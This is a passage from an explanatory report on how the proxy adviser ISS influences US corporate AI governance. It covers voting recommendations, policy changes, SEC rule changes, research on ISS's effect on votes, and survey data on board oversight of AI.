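# How far Institutional Shareholder Services influences corporate AI governance, and what its critics say

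## What is ISS, and how can it affect the way companies govern AI?

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) is an American firm that advises investors on how to vote at company meetings. Firms that do this are usually called proxy advisers, and ISS is the largest, followed by Glass Lewis. The main customers for its voting advice are institutional investors such as pension funds, asset managers and insurers, which hold shares on behalf of many people. ISS has no votes of its own, but it can affect how companies govern artificial intelligence (AI) by advising shareholders who do. Shareholders elect the directors who oversee a company's use of AI, and in recent years they have also voted on resolutions about AI itself.

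### Why investors buy voting advice

Publicly traded US companies normally hold an annual meeting where shareholders elect directors, approve the choice of auditor and vote on other items. Institutional investors rarely attend. They use proxy voting, in which they send instructions in advance and a representative, called a proxy, casts their votes at the meeting. Beforehand, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the board and the items up for a vote.

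Someone who owns shares in one company can do that reading in an evening. A fund that tracks a broad index may own 3,000 companies. With ten items on each ballot, it would have 30,000 decisions to make a year, most of them in the spring, when most US companies hold their meetings. Investment advisers that vote for clients also have a legal duty to vote in the clients' interest. Yet a fund gains little from reading carefully, since any benefit from a better-run company goes to all its shareholders, including those who read nothing. A proxy adviser reads each proxy statement once and sells the result to many clients, so each client pays far less than it would to do the work alone.

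The biggest asset managers have their own voting staff and treat the advisers' research as one input. Some institutions, including J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo, have adopted AI-enabled voting tools, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive*.

### What ISS sells

ISS (2025) traces its roots to 1985 and reports more than 3,400 staff and about 6,400 clients. The German stock-exchange group Deutsche Börse owns 80% of it, and the private equity firm General Atlantic owns the other 20%. Clients of its governance arm get a research report on each shareholder meeting, a recommendation on each item and a system for casting their votes. Other parts of the group sell company ratings, fund data and stock indices, including the DAX. A subsidiary, ISS-Corporate, serves companies rather than their investors, selling them data, tools and advice on governance, executive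 pay, sustainability and cyber risk. ISS acknowledges this as a potential conflict of interest.

ISS bases each recommendation on a written policy. Its published recommendations follow its benchmark policy, the standard set of guidelines for a given market. Clients can instead choose a specialty policy, such as those for labour-union funds, faith-based investors or investors with a more conservative outlook. Many clients have a custom policy made up of their own guidelines, which ISS may help write and then applies for them. ISS maintains that clients make the voting decisions under all of these arrangements.

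### One proposal, from filing to count

Suppose a shareholder in a large retail chain wants the board to report each year on how it oversees the company's use of AI. *USA Trends and Developments* (Hurd, Sawyer and Crofton, 2025) lists disclosure of AI use and risks among the usual requests in shareholder proposals on AI, along with outside evaluations and a board committee for AI.

In the months before the meeting, the shareholder sends the company a proposal of at most 500 words under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The shareholder must have held a minimum stake for long enough; $2,000 worth of shares is enough after three years. The company may offer part of what the shareholder wants if they withdraw the proposal, in which case no vote takes place. It may also leave the proposal out, arguing that the rule permits this. Otherwise, it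 prints the proposal in its proxy statement, nearly always with the board's advice to vote against it.

ISS analysts then compare the request with what the company already discloses, apply the benchmark policy and send clients their report, typically about two weeks before the meeting. If they find the disclosure thin and recommend a vote in favour, this is an adverse recommendation, because the board wants shareholders to vote against the request.

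A small pension fund that follows the benchmark policy receives that advice, but an asset manager with a custom policy may not. Its policy might require ISS to oppose any request for an AI report when a board committee already has responsibility for AI. If the retailer has such a committee, ISS will recommend that the asset manager vote against the proposal, giving the two clients opposite advice on the same item. A researcher who compared votes only with the benchmark recommendation would record the asset manager as having gone against ISS, even though it followed the advice ISS gave it.

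The voting system can fill in a client's voting instructions according to the policy the client has chosen, and the client can change them until the deadline. Critics call it robo-voting when clients let these instructions go through without reviewing them. After the meeting, the company reports the results to the SEC within four business days. Most shareholder proposals are non-binding, so a board may do nothing even if one passes. The following year, however, ISS's guidelines allow it to oppose the re-election of directors who ignored a majority vote.

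### Four routes to a company's AI governance

ISS influences AI governance most directly through its voting recommendations on AI proposals, but this is also its narrowest route because it affects only companies that receive such proposals. However, Hurd and colleagues cite ISS data showing that the number of AI proposals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. A company may also publish an AI policy before any vote to satisfy ISS or the proposal's filer, and vote counts don't capture this influence.

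Director elections affect far more companies, because practically every issuer holds them. ISS's *Concise Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) support nominees by default, except in listed circumstances. ISS's US guidelines have long included material failures of risk oversight among the grounds for opposing directors, and a costly AI failure could presumably qualify. ISS would have to judge this case by case, and boards would have no AI-specific test to prepare for.

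No vote at all enters into the Governance QualityScore, ISS's rating of companies' governance practices. The group's sustainability arm produces it for investors, separately from the voting recommendations. On October 29, 2025 ISS announced new questions on AI for US companies. As Ervine (2025), in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*, reported, they cover:

- whether the board has oversight of AI (question 468);
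- how many directors have AI skills (question 469);
- whether the company has policies and procedures for developing, deploying and monitoring AI (question 470).

ISS then gave companies from November 10 to 21 to check their data and submit changes before it released scores under the new method. This review may itself put pressure on companies, because whoever handled it had to look at what ISS had recorded about the board and AI, and knew that investors would see the same answers.

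The last route is the annual survey that ISS uses to develop its policies. The survey opens in the summer. ISS then holds roundtables with market participants and invites public comment on its draft changes, according to Fenwick's *ISS Opens Its 2026 Benchmark Policy Survey* (2026). New policies usually follow in November. ISS's *2025 Global Benchmark Policy Survey* (2025) drew 248 responses, 165 of them from investors and investor-affiliated organisations. According to Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season*, ISS asked whether companies should manage AI risk under a global framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, and investors were much keener on this than other respondents. ISS also asked about public disclosure of how boards oversee AI risk. Companies can learn from the questionnaire what ISS is considering expecting of them, months before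 it adopts any policy.

### No AI rule in the 2026 changes

ISS's interest in AI in autumn 2025 showed in its ratings of companies but did not lead to a voting rule. ISS's *Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025) came out on November 25, 2025 and took effect for meetings from February 1, 2026. Two law-firm accounts of the US changes, *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes* by Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland and Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates*, cover unequal voting rights, executive and director pay, share-based pay plans, and shareholder proposals on environmental and social topics. Neither lists a rule specific to AI.

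The change to environmental and social proposals still matters for AI. Until 2026 ISS generally supported proposals on several common topics unless there was good reason to side with the board. It now decides case by case on proposals for climate-risk and emissions reporting, workforce diversity, reports on human-rights standards and policies, and political spending. Bell and colleagues write that, for human-rights proposals, ISS considers what the company already discloses, how it compares with its peers, any recent violations or litigation, and the scope of the request.

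Some AI proposals fall under that heading. For example, ISS would once have started with a presumption in favor of a request that a technology company report on its human-rights policies for facial recognition, but it no longer does. ISS already judged requests to assess the human-rights risks of the same product case by case, so nothing changed for those. A proposal purely about board oversight of AI fits none of the four topics, so it probably didn't have that presumption before. It would come under ISS's general approach to environmental and social proposals, which was already case-by-case. For 2026, ISS added another factor to that approach, the proposal's effect on shareholders' interests and rights.

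ISS cited a fall in the number of such proposals, changing regulation and better disclosure by companies as reasons for the shift, according to Bell and colleagues. Cooley mentions changing investor sentiment and low support at meetings. Cooley's own view is that the move is probably also a response to complaints from industry groups and politicians that proxy advisers backed these proposals without regard to the individual company or to shareholder returns.

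ISS does not appear to have published its 2027 benchmark policy by early December 2026, and the survey that informs it gives little sign of an AI rule. *ISS Annual Policy Survey Signals 2027 Changes* (Goltser and Descovich, 2026) summarises the questions of interest to US companies and investors. These include directors' tenure, half-yearly financial reporting, executive pay and reduced climate disclosure, but not AI. ISS could still raise AI through its roundtables.

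### Glass Lewis has a rule, with a high threshold

Glass Lewis had gone further a year earlier, at least in its written policy. Hurd and colleagues describe the section on AI oversight that it added to its 2025 guidelines. Glass Lewis does not normally base recommendations on how a company oversees AI or what it discloses about it. But it may recommend votes against directors if inadequate oversight or management of AI has caused material harm to shareholders and it finds the board's oversight, response or disclosures insufficient.

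Under Glass Lewis's rule, directors of a company with no AI policy and no committee in charge risk losing the firm's support only if something goes badly wrong, and even then a convincing response from the board can prevent this. ISS could reach much the same result through its general provision on risk oversight, but Glass Lewis's rule means directors know in advance that they could lose its support over AI. A single house rule may matter less in future because Glass Lewis has announced a move to customised voting policies for 2027. Cooley saw no sign that ISS would change its own model so fundamentally.

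### Rule 14a-8 and access to the ballot

ISS can advise on an AI proposal only if the proposal gets onto the ballot, and shareholders rely on Rule 14a-8 to get it there. The rule requires a company to print a qualifying proposal in its own proxy materials. For decades, a company that wanted to leave one out would first write to the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) explains that the staff would respond, and that a favourable reply, known as a no-action letter, assured the company that the staff would not recommend enforcement over the omission.

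The SEC's staff have since withdrawn from this role. On November 17, 2025, they announced that for the coming season they would express no view on exclusions, except where a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law. Baker Botts' *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals* attributes the change to limited resources and the guidance already available. A company that declared it had a reasonable basis for exclusion could still obtain a generic letter of no objection. Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the season a "proof of concept" in July 2026. On August 14, the staff ended both the state-law exception and the letters. Companies must still notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before they file the final proxy statement.

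Under its existing procedures, ISS recommends voting against directors, or the whole board, when a company omits a shareholder proposal without no-action relief from the SEC, a court ruling or the filer's withdrawal. The SEC no longer offers no-action relief. Cooley thought ISS was unlikely to oppose directors in every such case, and equally unlikely to want to judge each exclusion itself, as the SEC's staff used to.

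On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 altogether. It argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes into matters of state law. It also argues that many of the original justifications have not held up, and that the federal rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's governing documents would determine the role of shareholder proposals. A related amendment would give management more freedom to vote shareholders' shares on proposals raised at the meeting but absent from the company's proxy materials, unless those shareholders opt out.

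Adoption would probably leave ISS with far fewer AI proposals to advise on. The retail shareholder in the example would depend on the law of the state of incorporation and on bylaws that the company's board can often rewrite. Director elections and the QualityScore would continue as before.

The SEC has so far only proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which remains in force. In *Lobby Day*, a briefing for opponents of the change, McRitchie (2026) says public comments closed on November 20 and warns that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. McRitchie also objects that the SEC estimates companies would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule.

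## How far do ISS recommendations move shareholder votes?

Shareholder support is much lower for items that ISS opposes than for items it supports. Most research on this concerns say-on-pay, the advisory shareholder vote on executive pay. Malenko and Shen (2018) examined 2,020 of these votes at US companies in 2010 and 2011. Average support was 93.2% when ISS backed the pay plan and 68.9% when ISS opposed it.

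This difference in average support, or vote gap, is about 24 percentage points, but it doesn't show that ISS moved 24% of the votes. If a chief executive gets a large raise after the share price has halved, many investors will object without prompting from ISS. ISS made this argument in its own defence in 2012, attributing the correlation to principles it shares with many investors.

Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, give four reasons why votes might match ISS's advice:

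- Shareholders and ISS react separately to the same facts.
- Shareholders learn the facts from ISS's report, then make up their own minds.
- Shareholders hired ISS because they already agreed with its approach.
- Shareholders vote a certain way because ISS recommends it.

Choi and colleagues regard only the last of these as true causation. That definition is narrow, since a company that loses votes because investors read about its pay plan in an ISS report would have kept them if ISS had written nothing.

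### A cutoff in ISS's pay reviews

The cleanest test of ISS's influence on votes would be for ISS to choose its recommendations at random. Malenko and Shen found something close to this in how ISS screened companies in 2010 and 2011. ISS compared each company's total shareholder return (the change in its share price plus dividends) over one year and over three years with the median for its industry. A company below the median on both got an in-depth review of its pay practices. Other companies usually got a favourable recommendation without one.

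Malenko and Shen compared companies just above and just below the cutoff. These companies are much alike, and small movements in share prices can decide which side they land on. Comparing companies far below the median with the best performers would prove little, because the weaker companies may well have worse pay plans. The chance of an adverse recommendation rose from about 10% just above the cutoff to 25% just below it. Support for the pay plans was also lower just below the cutoff, though it should have been about the same on both sides if investors had ignored ISS.

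Malenko and Shen estimated the size of the effect by dividing the drop in support by the rise in adverse recommendations. Their rough estimate uses companies within ten percentage points of the cutoff. Adverse recommendations were about 20 points more common just below the cutoff than just above it, and average support was about 5 points lower. If only the extra adverse recommendations caused that drop, each must have reduced a company's support by about 25 points (5 ÷ 0.20). A formal estimate, from 403 votes within five points of the cutoff, was also about 25 points and changed little after controlling for pay, ownership and company size.

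Several checks support this reading. Support didn't drop at the cutoff in 2012, the year ISS stopped using the rule. Executive pay and other company characteristics didn't jump at the cutoff. Companies would also have struggled to move themselves across it, because it depended on share prices throughout their industry.

The 25-point estimate is imprecise. Malenko and Shen report that it is significant at the 5% level, which usually means it missed the stricter 1% level. If so, the margin of error is around 20 points or more in either direction. The data make it unlikely that ISS had no effect, but the true effect could be well below 25 points. The method also can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the report that came with it. Companies below the cutoff got a closer review, so the reports ISS's clients received may have contained more criticism.

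Strictly, the result applies only to pay votes in those two years at companies near the cutoff. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko (2016) urges caution about extending it to other kinds of vote. But she argues that the effect may hold more widely for say-on-pay, because the simple correlation between ISS's advice and pay votes was stable across companies and years. This assumes that opinions shared by ISS and shareholders inflate the correlation as little elsewhere as they seem to have near the cutoff.

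A loss of 25 points rarely defeats a pay plan. ISS opposed 256 plans in the sample, and 29 of them failed. But a loss that size would take a typical plan from about 93% support to 68%, and ISS's guidelines at the time expected boards to respond when support fell below 70%. If a board's response was inadequate, ISS could oppose directors at a later meeting. Malenko and Shen also found a stronger effect at companies whose institutional shareholders were more dispersed, had small positions or had high turnover. Such investors have less reason to do their own research.

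### Lower estimates from director elections

Choi and colleagues studied about 16,000 director nominations in uncontested elections in 2005 and 2006. After controlling for publicly known reasons to oppose a director, such as poor attendance or ignoring a shareholder proposal that had won a majority, they found that an adverse ISS recommendation was associated with about 13 percentage points less support at the median. They treat this as an upper limit on ISS's influence, since both ISS and investors knew things about directors that the data did not include.

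Choi and colleagues next compared institutions with individual investors, who rarely see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed a director, support was 17.7 percentage points lower among institutions and about 7 points lower among individuals. The researchers assumed that institutional support would have been 7 points lower even without ISS's advice, and attributed the remaining 10.7 points to ISS. Because institutions held 60% of the shares, this effect equaled 6.4% of the total vote. Based on all their tests, they estimated that ISS influences 6% to 10% of votes.

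Individuals' votes are an imperfect guide to how institutions would have voted without ISS. At the time, brokers cast about 19% of all votes without instructions from the shares' owners, nearly always for the board's nominees, and the data include these among individuals' votes. This makes individuals look more supportive of boards than they were, and ISS more influential. The estimate of ISS's influence would also be too high if institutions chose ISS because they already shared its views. It could be too low if, without ISS, these institutions would have paid less attention to directors' failings than individuals do.

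Later evidence shows a much sharper contrast between institutional and individual investors. *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) cites a study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick in which ISS opposition was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions and only 2% among individuals. This is a correlation, and Larcker and Tayan consider the degree of ISS's influence unsettled.

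The estimates of 25 points for pay votes and 6% to 10% for director elections may both be right, because they cover different votes in different years. Investors may follow ISS more readily on pay, where a vote against doesn't remove anyone from the board. The 25-point estimate also has a wide margin of error, so the true figure could be closer to the one for directors. Neither study covers shareholder proposals, including those on AI.

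### Comparing ISS's customers with other funds

Shu (2020) covers more kinds of vote. US mutual funds must report how they voted, and the voting systems of ISS and Glass Lewis format these filings differently. Shu used the formatting to work out which firm served each fund, then compared how ISS's customers and other funds voted on the same items. Because both groups were judging the same directors and pay plans, the quality of those directors and plans can't explain any difference in how the groups voted.

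An early version of Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* reports that ISS's customers were 17 percentage points more likely than other funds to vote against a director whom ISS opposed in 2012, and 27 points more likely in 2017. For say-on-pay votes, the difference grew from 18 to 26 points over the same period. The published version gives an overall figure of 20 points for directors.

Funds that already agree with ISS may be more likely to hire it, so Shu looked at fund families that changed platforms. When 32 families moved to ISS's platform, their agreement with ISS on contentious director elections rose by 22%, and when 46 families left, theirs fell by 20%. This is good evidence of influence, though a fund might change provider because its views on governance have changed.

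Shu's figures cover only ISS's customers, while the earlier estimates cover the whole vote. By Shu's count, ISS had 48% of the mutual-fund assets under advice in 2021. A 20-point effect on about half of those assets would move these funds' combined vote by roughly 10 points, the top of the range that Choi and colleagues gave.

Part of the effect may come from convenience, since a ballot that arrives already filled in is easy to leave unchanged. Among funds that bought advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis, those that voted through ISS's system agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those that voted through Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 percentage points more often.

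### How common is robo-voting?

Some investors appear to copy ISS's recommendations wholesale. The American Council for Capital Formation's *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018) identified 175 institutions, with more than $5 trillion in assets, that voted with ISS over 95% of the time. The council, a pro-business think tank, presents this as automatic voting.

A 95% match is weak evidence of that, because most ballot items are routine and ISS usually sides with the board. At S&P 500 companies in 2026, for example, ISS opposed only 3% of directors in uncontested elections. An investor who voted for every nominee without reading an ISS report would have matched ISS on 97% of those votes. Vanguard, which has its own detailed voting policies, matched ISS on 94% of almost 800,000 proposals, just below the council's 95% threshold.

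That Vanguard figure comes from *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, a paper by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The paper used a stricter test, counting only institutions that voted on at least 100 resolutions a year and matched at least 99.5% of the "for" recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis. It found 114 such institutions in 2020, almost 6% fewer than in 2019. Together they managed about $5 trillion, and 86% of them followed ISS.

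Even this test is flawed, because it counts only recommendations to vote in favour. An institution that voted yes on everything would pass, even though it went against ISS every time ISS advised a no. The institute's closer look at the State of Wisconsin Investment Board provides stronger evidence. Over five years, the board followed ISS on all 275 votes about directors' non-compete restrictions, including 29 where ISS was opposed. The main test did not detect this because the board's overall match with ISS was only 94%.

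Shu found that the share of ISS customers who followed nearly all of its recommendations, a practice known as robo-voting, rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. Robo-voting was more common among smaller investors and those offering index funds. The Manhattan Institute also gives Shu's 2017 figure as 23% but quotes a starting point of 5% in 2007, so the rate of growth is less certain than the 2017 level.

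#### Custom policies

ISS's main reply is that most clients don't use its benchmark policy. In 2022, about 86% of the shares it voted for clients were voted under custom policies. An automatic vote under a client's own policy can reflect a decision the client made before proxy season began.

The most detailed evidence concerns Glass Lewis's clients. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) used Glass Lewis's records from 2011 to 2017 and found that about 80% of funds received custom recommendations. Among automatically submitted ballots, 95.4% of those from funds without a custom policy matched Glass Lewis's benchmark on every item. For funds with a custom policy, the share was 74.5% overall and 58.6% at meetings with an environmental or social proposal.

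A fund can vote automatically and still depart from the benchmark, so studies that count departures as a sign of independent research may overstate how much research funds do. But a custom policy may differ very little from the benchmark. Some of Glass Lewis's clients had made only a few small changes to its benchmark, and ISS's 86% would include clients like these.

Hu and colleagues also found that funds submitted 36% of ballots by hand, and did so more often at contentious meetings. Funds with custom policies increased their manual voting at such meetings more than other funds did. Automatic voting on routine items may therefore free up time for harder ones, which would often include AI proposals.

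#### ISS also follows its clients

Investors also influence ISS. Choi and colleagues found no director or company characteristic that made ISS less likely to support a nominee but shareholders more likely to. They argue that ISS would lose clients to competitors if its recommendations diverged from its clients' views. Shu later found that proxy advisers were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had disagreed with it. Some investors who appear to follow ISS are therefore getting advice that reflects what they already think, although a small fund may still be following the preferences of ISS's larger clients.

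The biggest managers are also freer to disagree with ISS. By the Manhattan Institute's measure, State Street voted in lockstep with ISS on only 6% of shareholder-proposal topics, compared with 43% for the Wisconsin board. This helps explain why ISS's support often isn't enough for a proposal to win. In the first half of 2026, ISS supported 66% of the 160 shareholder governance proposals at S&P 500 companies, but only 12 of the 160 won a majority.

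### Did ISS lose influence in 2026?

Those figures come from *Staying Alive*, a July 2026 analysis by Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives. Teneo concludes that ISS's influence has not waned. The say-on-pay vote gap at S&P 500 companies widened from 26 points in 2025 to 28 in 2026, though it had been 33 in 2023. The gap for shareholders' social proposals, which would include many AI proposals, grew from 18 to 24 points. The gap shrank from 35 to 23 points for governance proposals, and slightly for votes on directors.

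Westcott (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, written for Alliance Advisors, a firm that helps companies with shareholder votes. Across all US public companies, pay plans that ISS opposed won 74% support on average in the first half of 2026, up from 72.6% a year earlier. Westcott says this is because investors increasingly rely on their own evaluations of pay.

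Westcott doesn't give a vote gap, but the other figures in the review imply one of about 20 points, well below Teneo's 28. ISS opposed 12.1% of the pay plans, and those plans averaged 74% support. Average support across all the plans was 91.4%, so the ones ISS did not oppose must have averaged about 93.8%, since (91.4 − 0.121 × 74) ÷ 0.879 = 93.8.

The same calculation gives a rough figure for 2025, when average support was 90.6%. Westcott writes that ISS opposed fewer plans in 2026, so the share it opposed in 2025 was presumably above the 2026 figure of 12.1%. That puts the 2025 gap at 20.5 points or more. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, but perhaps only by about a point.

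Both accounts can be right. Westcott's figures imply a sample of roughly 2,600 companies, and the S&P 500 would make up less than a fifth of it, so the gap could easily have widened among the largest companies while it narrowed among the rest.

Both changes may have little to do with ISS's influence, however. ISS opposed 8.3% of S&P 500 pay plans in 2026, down from 9.2%. If ISS gave more companies the benefit of the doubt in close cases, as Teneo suggests it may have, the plans it still opposed would have been worse on average and would have lost more votes anyway. In Westcott's larger sample, support for pay plans in general rose after a strong year for share prices, which probably explains part of the rise from 72.6% to 74%. Teneo and Westcott also advise issuers, and Teneo's business benefits from its message that companies must keep watching ISS.

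### AI voting tools

*Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) describes the AI voting tools at JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo as part of a move away from outside proxy advisers. JPMorgan manages $4.8 trillion and Wells Fargo $2.5 trillion. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has long criticized ISS and Glass Lewis.

How many votes ISS loses to this depends on how closely the two institutions followed its advice before. Managers of their size can afford their own research, so the loss may be smaller than $7.3 trillion suggests. The say-on-pay gap at S&P 500 companies widened in 2026 even with these tools in use. The risk to ISS would be greater if the tools became cheap enough for smaller funds, which rely on its advice the most. Those funds might then follow the AI's choices without reviewing them, as some now do with ISS's recommendations.

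## Has pressure from ISS led companies to adopt AI oversight, policies and disclosures?

Many more large US companies now describe how their boards oversee AI than in 2022. ISS has encouraged this, but so have investors and regulators, and there is little evidence that companies acted because of ISS. ISS also has not consistently supported AI governance measures in its voting advice. It has backed several requests for information about AI but opposed a 2026 proposal to give one of Alphabet's board committees formal responsibility for AI.

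### ISS's advice on AI proposals

In *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien (2024) of FTI Consulting reviewed 23 proposals that shareholders submitted to US companies between January 2023 and June 2024. Twenty went to a vote and none passed. Glass Lewis supported 17 of them. The reviewers knew ISS's advice on only seven, and ISS supported six of those. ISS opposed a request for Microsoft to report on AI misinformation because it thought the company already disclosed enough.

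The proposal at Apple was probably among the six, since FTI had already studied how the advisers approached it. The proposal asked for a report on Apple's use of AI and any ethical guidelines, and won 37.5% of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix came closest to passing, with 43.3%. Glass Lewis supported the Netflix proposal, but neither Cavé and colleagues nor Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024) gives ISS's recommendation.

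In 2025 ISS opposed most environmental and social proposals, the category that includes most AI proposals. *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2025) reports that ISS supported 12% of these proposals, down from 55% in 2024, excluding those from conservative groups. But ISS backed two AI proposals from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, which wanted technology companies to report on the risks of using data unethically to train AI. Glass Lewis backed four of the group's proposals. Neither adviser supported proposals asking Amazon and Meta to explain how they would meet their climate goals while expanding AI data centres, though the Amazon proposal still won 20.1% of the vote.

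ISS's retreat gives a rough idea of how much its support affects the vote on such proposals. In the wider group, average support fell from 19.7% to 14.8% as the share of proposals ISS backed fell by 43 percentage points. If ISS had caused the whole decline, losing its recommendation would have lowered a proposal's support by about 11 points (4.9 ÷ 0.43). ISS's real effect may have been smaller because investors also had their own reasons for withdrawing support, though the mix of proposals changed too.

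The gap in votes is much larger. The Society for Corporate Governance's *2025 proxy season takeaways* (2025) reports that environmental and social proposals averaged 33% support when both advisers backed them and 8% when both opposed them. Proposals from conservative groups probably widen this gap, because the advisers rarely support them and they averaged only about 2% support.

#### The 2026 votes at Alphabet

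ISS supported NLPC's AI data proposals again in 2026, at Alphabet and Meta. It opposed left-leaning shareholders' proposals at Alphabet on misinformation, surveillance and board oversight, according to Westcott.

Alphabet's published results understate support among outside shareholders. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the company's founders control 52.9% of the votes through special shares. If the founders opposed every proposal and all other shareholders voted, outsiders cast the remaining 47.1%, so dividing each result by 0.471 gives their support.

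| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | ISS's advice | Share of all votes | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data in AI | For | 12.3% | 26% |
| AI misinformation | Against | 9.3% | 20% |
| Surveillance and censorship | Against | 6% | 13% |
| Board oversight of AI | Against | 3.7% | 8% |

These estimates are probably low, because some outside shareholders don't vote. In *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, Stewart and Meng (2025) calculated that an Alphabet misinformation proposal that won 18% of all votes in 2024 had 46% of the independent vote, which implies that independent shareholders cast about 39% of all votes. If they cast the same share in 2026, outside support for the data proposal would be about 31%.

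The proposal that ISS backed won the most support, but on the first estimate it was only 6 points ahead of the misinformation proposal. The weak vote on board oversight can be explained without ISS. That proposal asked Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for AI, and investors tend to leave such arrangements to the board. Glass Lewis adds that they may worry about overloading audit committees. A similar proposal at Alphabet won only 7% in 2024.

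#### How investors voted

The largest US asset managers rarely supported AI proposals. Stewart and Meng examined 15 proposals from late 2023 to early 2025, and found that BlackRock backed one, while Vanguard and State Street backed none. The 20 US managers in the study supported 30% of the proposals on average, compared with 77% for the 15 European managers.

Some smaller managers may have relied on a proxy adviser. Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Principal gave the same explanation, word for word, for supporting the 2024 misinformation proposal at Alphabet. Allianz and Legal & General explained their votes at the restaurant chain Chipotle in sentences that differ only in the spelling of "labor". They probably took this wording from a shared source, and an adviser's research report is an obvious candidate. But Stewart and Meng don't identify the source, and a manager can borrow an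 explanation for a vote it would have cast anyway.

ISS also passed up a chance to press the issue through director elections. Amazon left seven shareholder proposals off its 2026 ballot, including one on responsible AI. The SOC Investment Group, a union coalition, urged shareholders to vote against the directors it blamed for the omissions. ISS supported the directors, and each won at least 90% of the vote.

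### How many companies have adopted AI oversight and policies?

Estimates of the share of companies with board oversight of AI range from 6% to 54%, largely because the surveys cover different companies and count different things. Two come from ISS-Corporate, ISS's corporate advisory arm: *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* (2026) and Rizak and Lomax's *AI in Focus in 2025*. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) uses data from the QualityScore. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports Glass Lewis's figures. The Russell 3000 is an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US public companies.

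| Survey | Companies | Data from | Board oversight of AI | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizak and Lomax | S&P 500 | 2024 | 31%, including director expertise | Not given |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2025 | 22% | 24% |
| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000 | 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% | 45% |
| ISS Governance | 3,048 in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | January 2026 | 8% | 9% |

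The figures for AI oversight at S&P 500 companies, 31% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, don't show a decline because the first uses a broader definition. Rizak and Lomax, who reported the 31%, counted any company that had a director with AI expertise or an AI ethics board, or whose directors had only discussed AI during the year. They counted a former employee of an AI company as an expert. Only 11% to 14% of companies explicitly gave the board or a committee responsibility for AI, which is the better figure to compare with the 22%.

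Company size explains much of the remaining difference. Wenger's 54% is 54 of the 100 largest companies. ISS-Corporate's 22% is about 110 of the S&P 500, which leaves 56 among the other 400, or 14%. ISS Governance found 245 companies in its whole sample, and subtracting the same 110 leaves 135 among about 2,550 smaller companies, or 5%. These calculations are rough because the firms may read the same disclosure differently, but they suggest that AI oversight is common among the very largest companies and rare among small ones.

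Companies that oversee AI don't always have an AI policy. In Wenger's sample, only 28% of companies disclosed both oversight and a policy, and 29% disclosed neither. In ISS Governance's sample, 16% had a director with AI skills, nearly twice the share with an AI policy.

All these surveys measure disclosure, which can change even if governance doesn't. When Netflix's board opposed the 2024 proposal, it said the company already had guidelines for some AI tools and that managers regularly briefed directors on AI. A company like this could add a sentence about these practices to its proxy statement and be counted as a new adopter in the next survey.

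Companies have been much quicker to report AI as a risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their 10-Ks in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, and they can be sued for leaving one out. No equivalent rule requires them to name the committee that oversees AI.

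### Did companies act before ISS applied pressure?

The QualityScore's questions on AI can't explain most of this growth, because ISS announced them only in October 2025. The share of S&P 500 companies with some AI oversight or expertise, by Rizak and Lomax's broad measure, had already grown by more than 150% between 2022 and 2024. Smith and Nashed (2025) report in *2025 Proxy Season Review* that the number of S&P 500 companies assigning AI to a board committee more than tripled in 2025. Most of those companies would have published their proxy statements in the spring, months before ISS's announcement. ISS Governance's figures from January 2026 are therefore closer to a baseline for the new questions than a measure of their effect.

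ISS could have had an influence earlier through its voting advice. The jump in 2025 followed the high votes at Apple and Netflix in 2024, and boards may have wanted to avoid a similar proposal. After its vote, Apple announced that it would disclose how it uses and oversees generative AI, according to AllianceBernstein's *2024 US Proxy Season Review*, which mistakenly describes the proposal as about disinformation. If ISS's support raised Apple's vote, and the vote prompted the announcement, ISS deserves some credit. But Apple might have published the information anyway as it introduced more AI features.

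ISS has since added less formal pressure. Its analysis of the January 2026 data suggests that investors raise missing AI policies with companies. ISS-Corporate publicises an ISS survey in which 58% of investors wanted companies that use AI heavily to assess its risks now under a global framework. Companies may respond to this pressure, but its effects would be hard to distinguish from those of the investors' own requests.

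### Commitments in exchange for withdrawal

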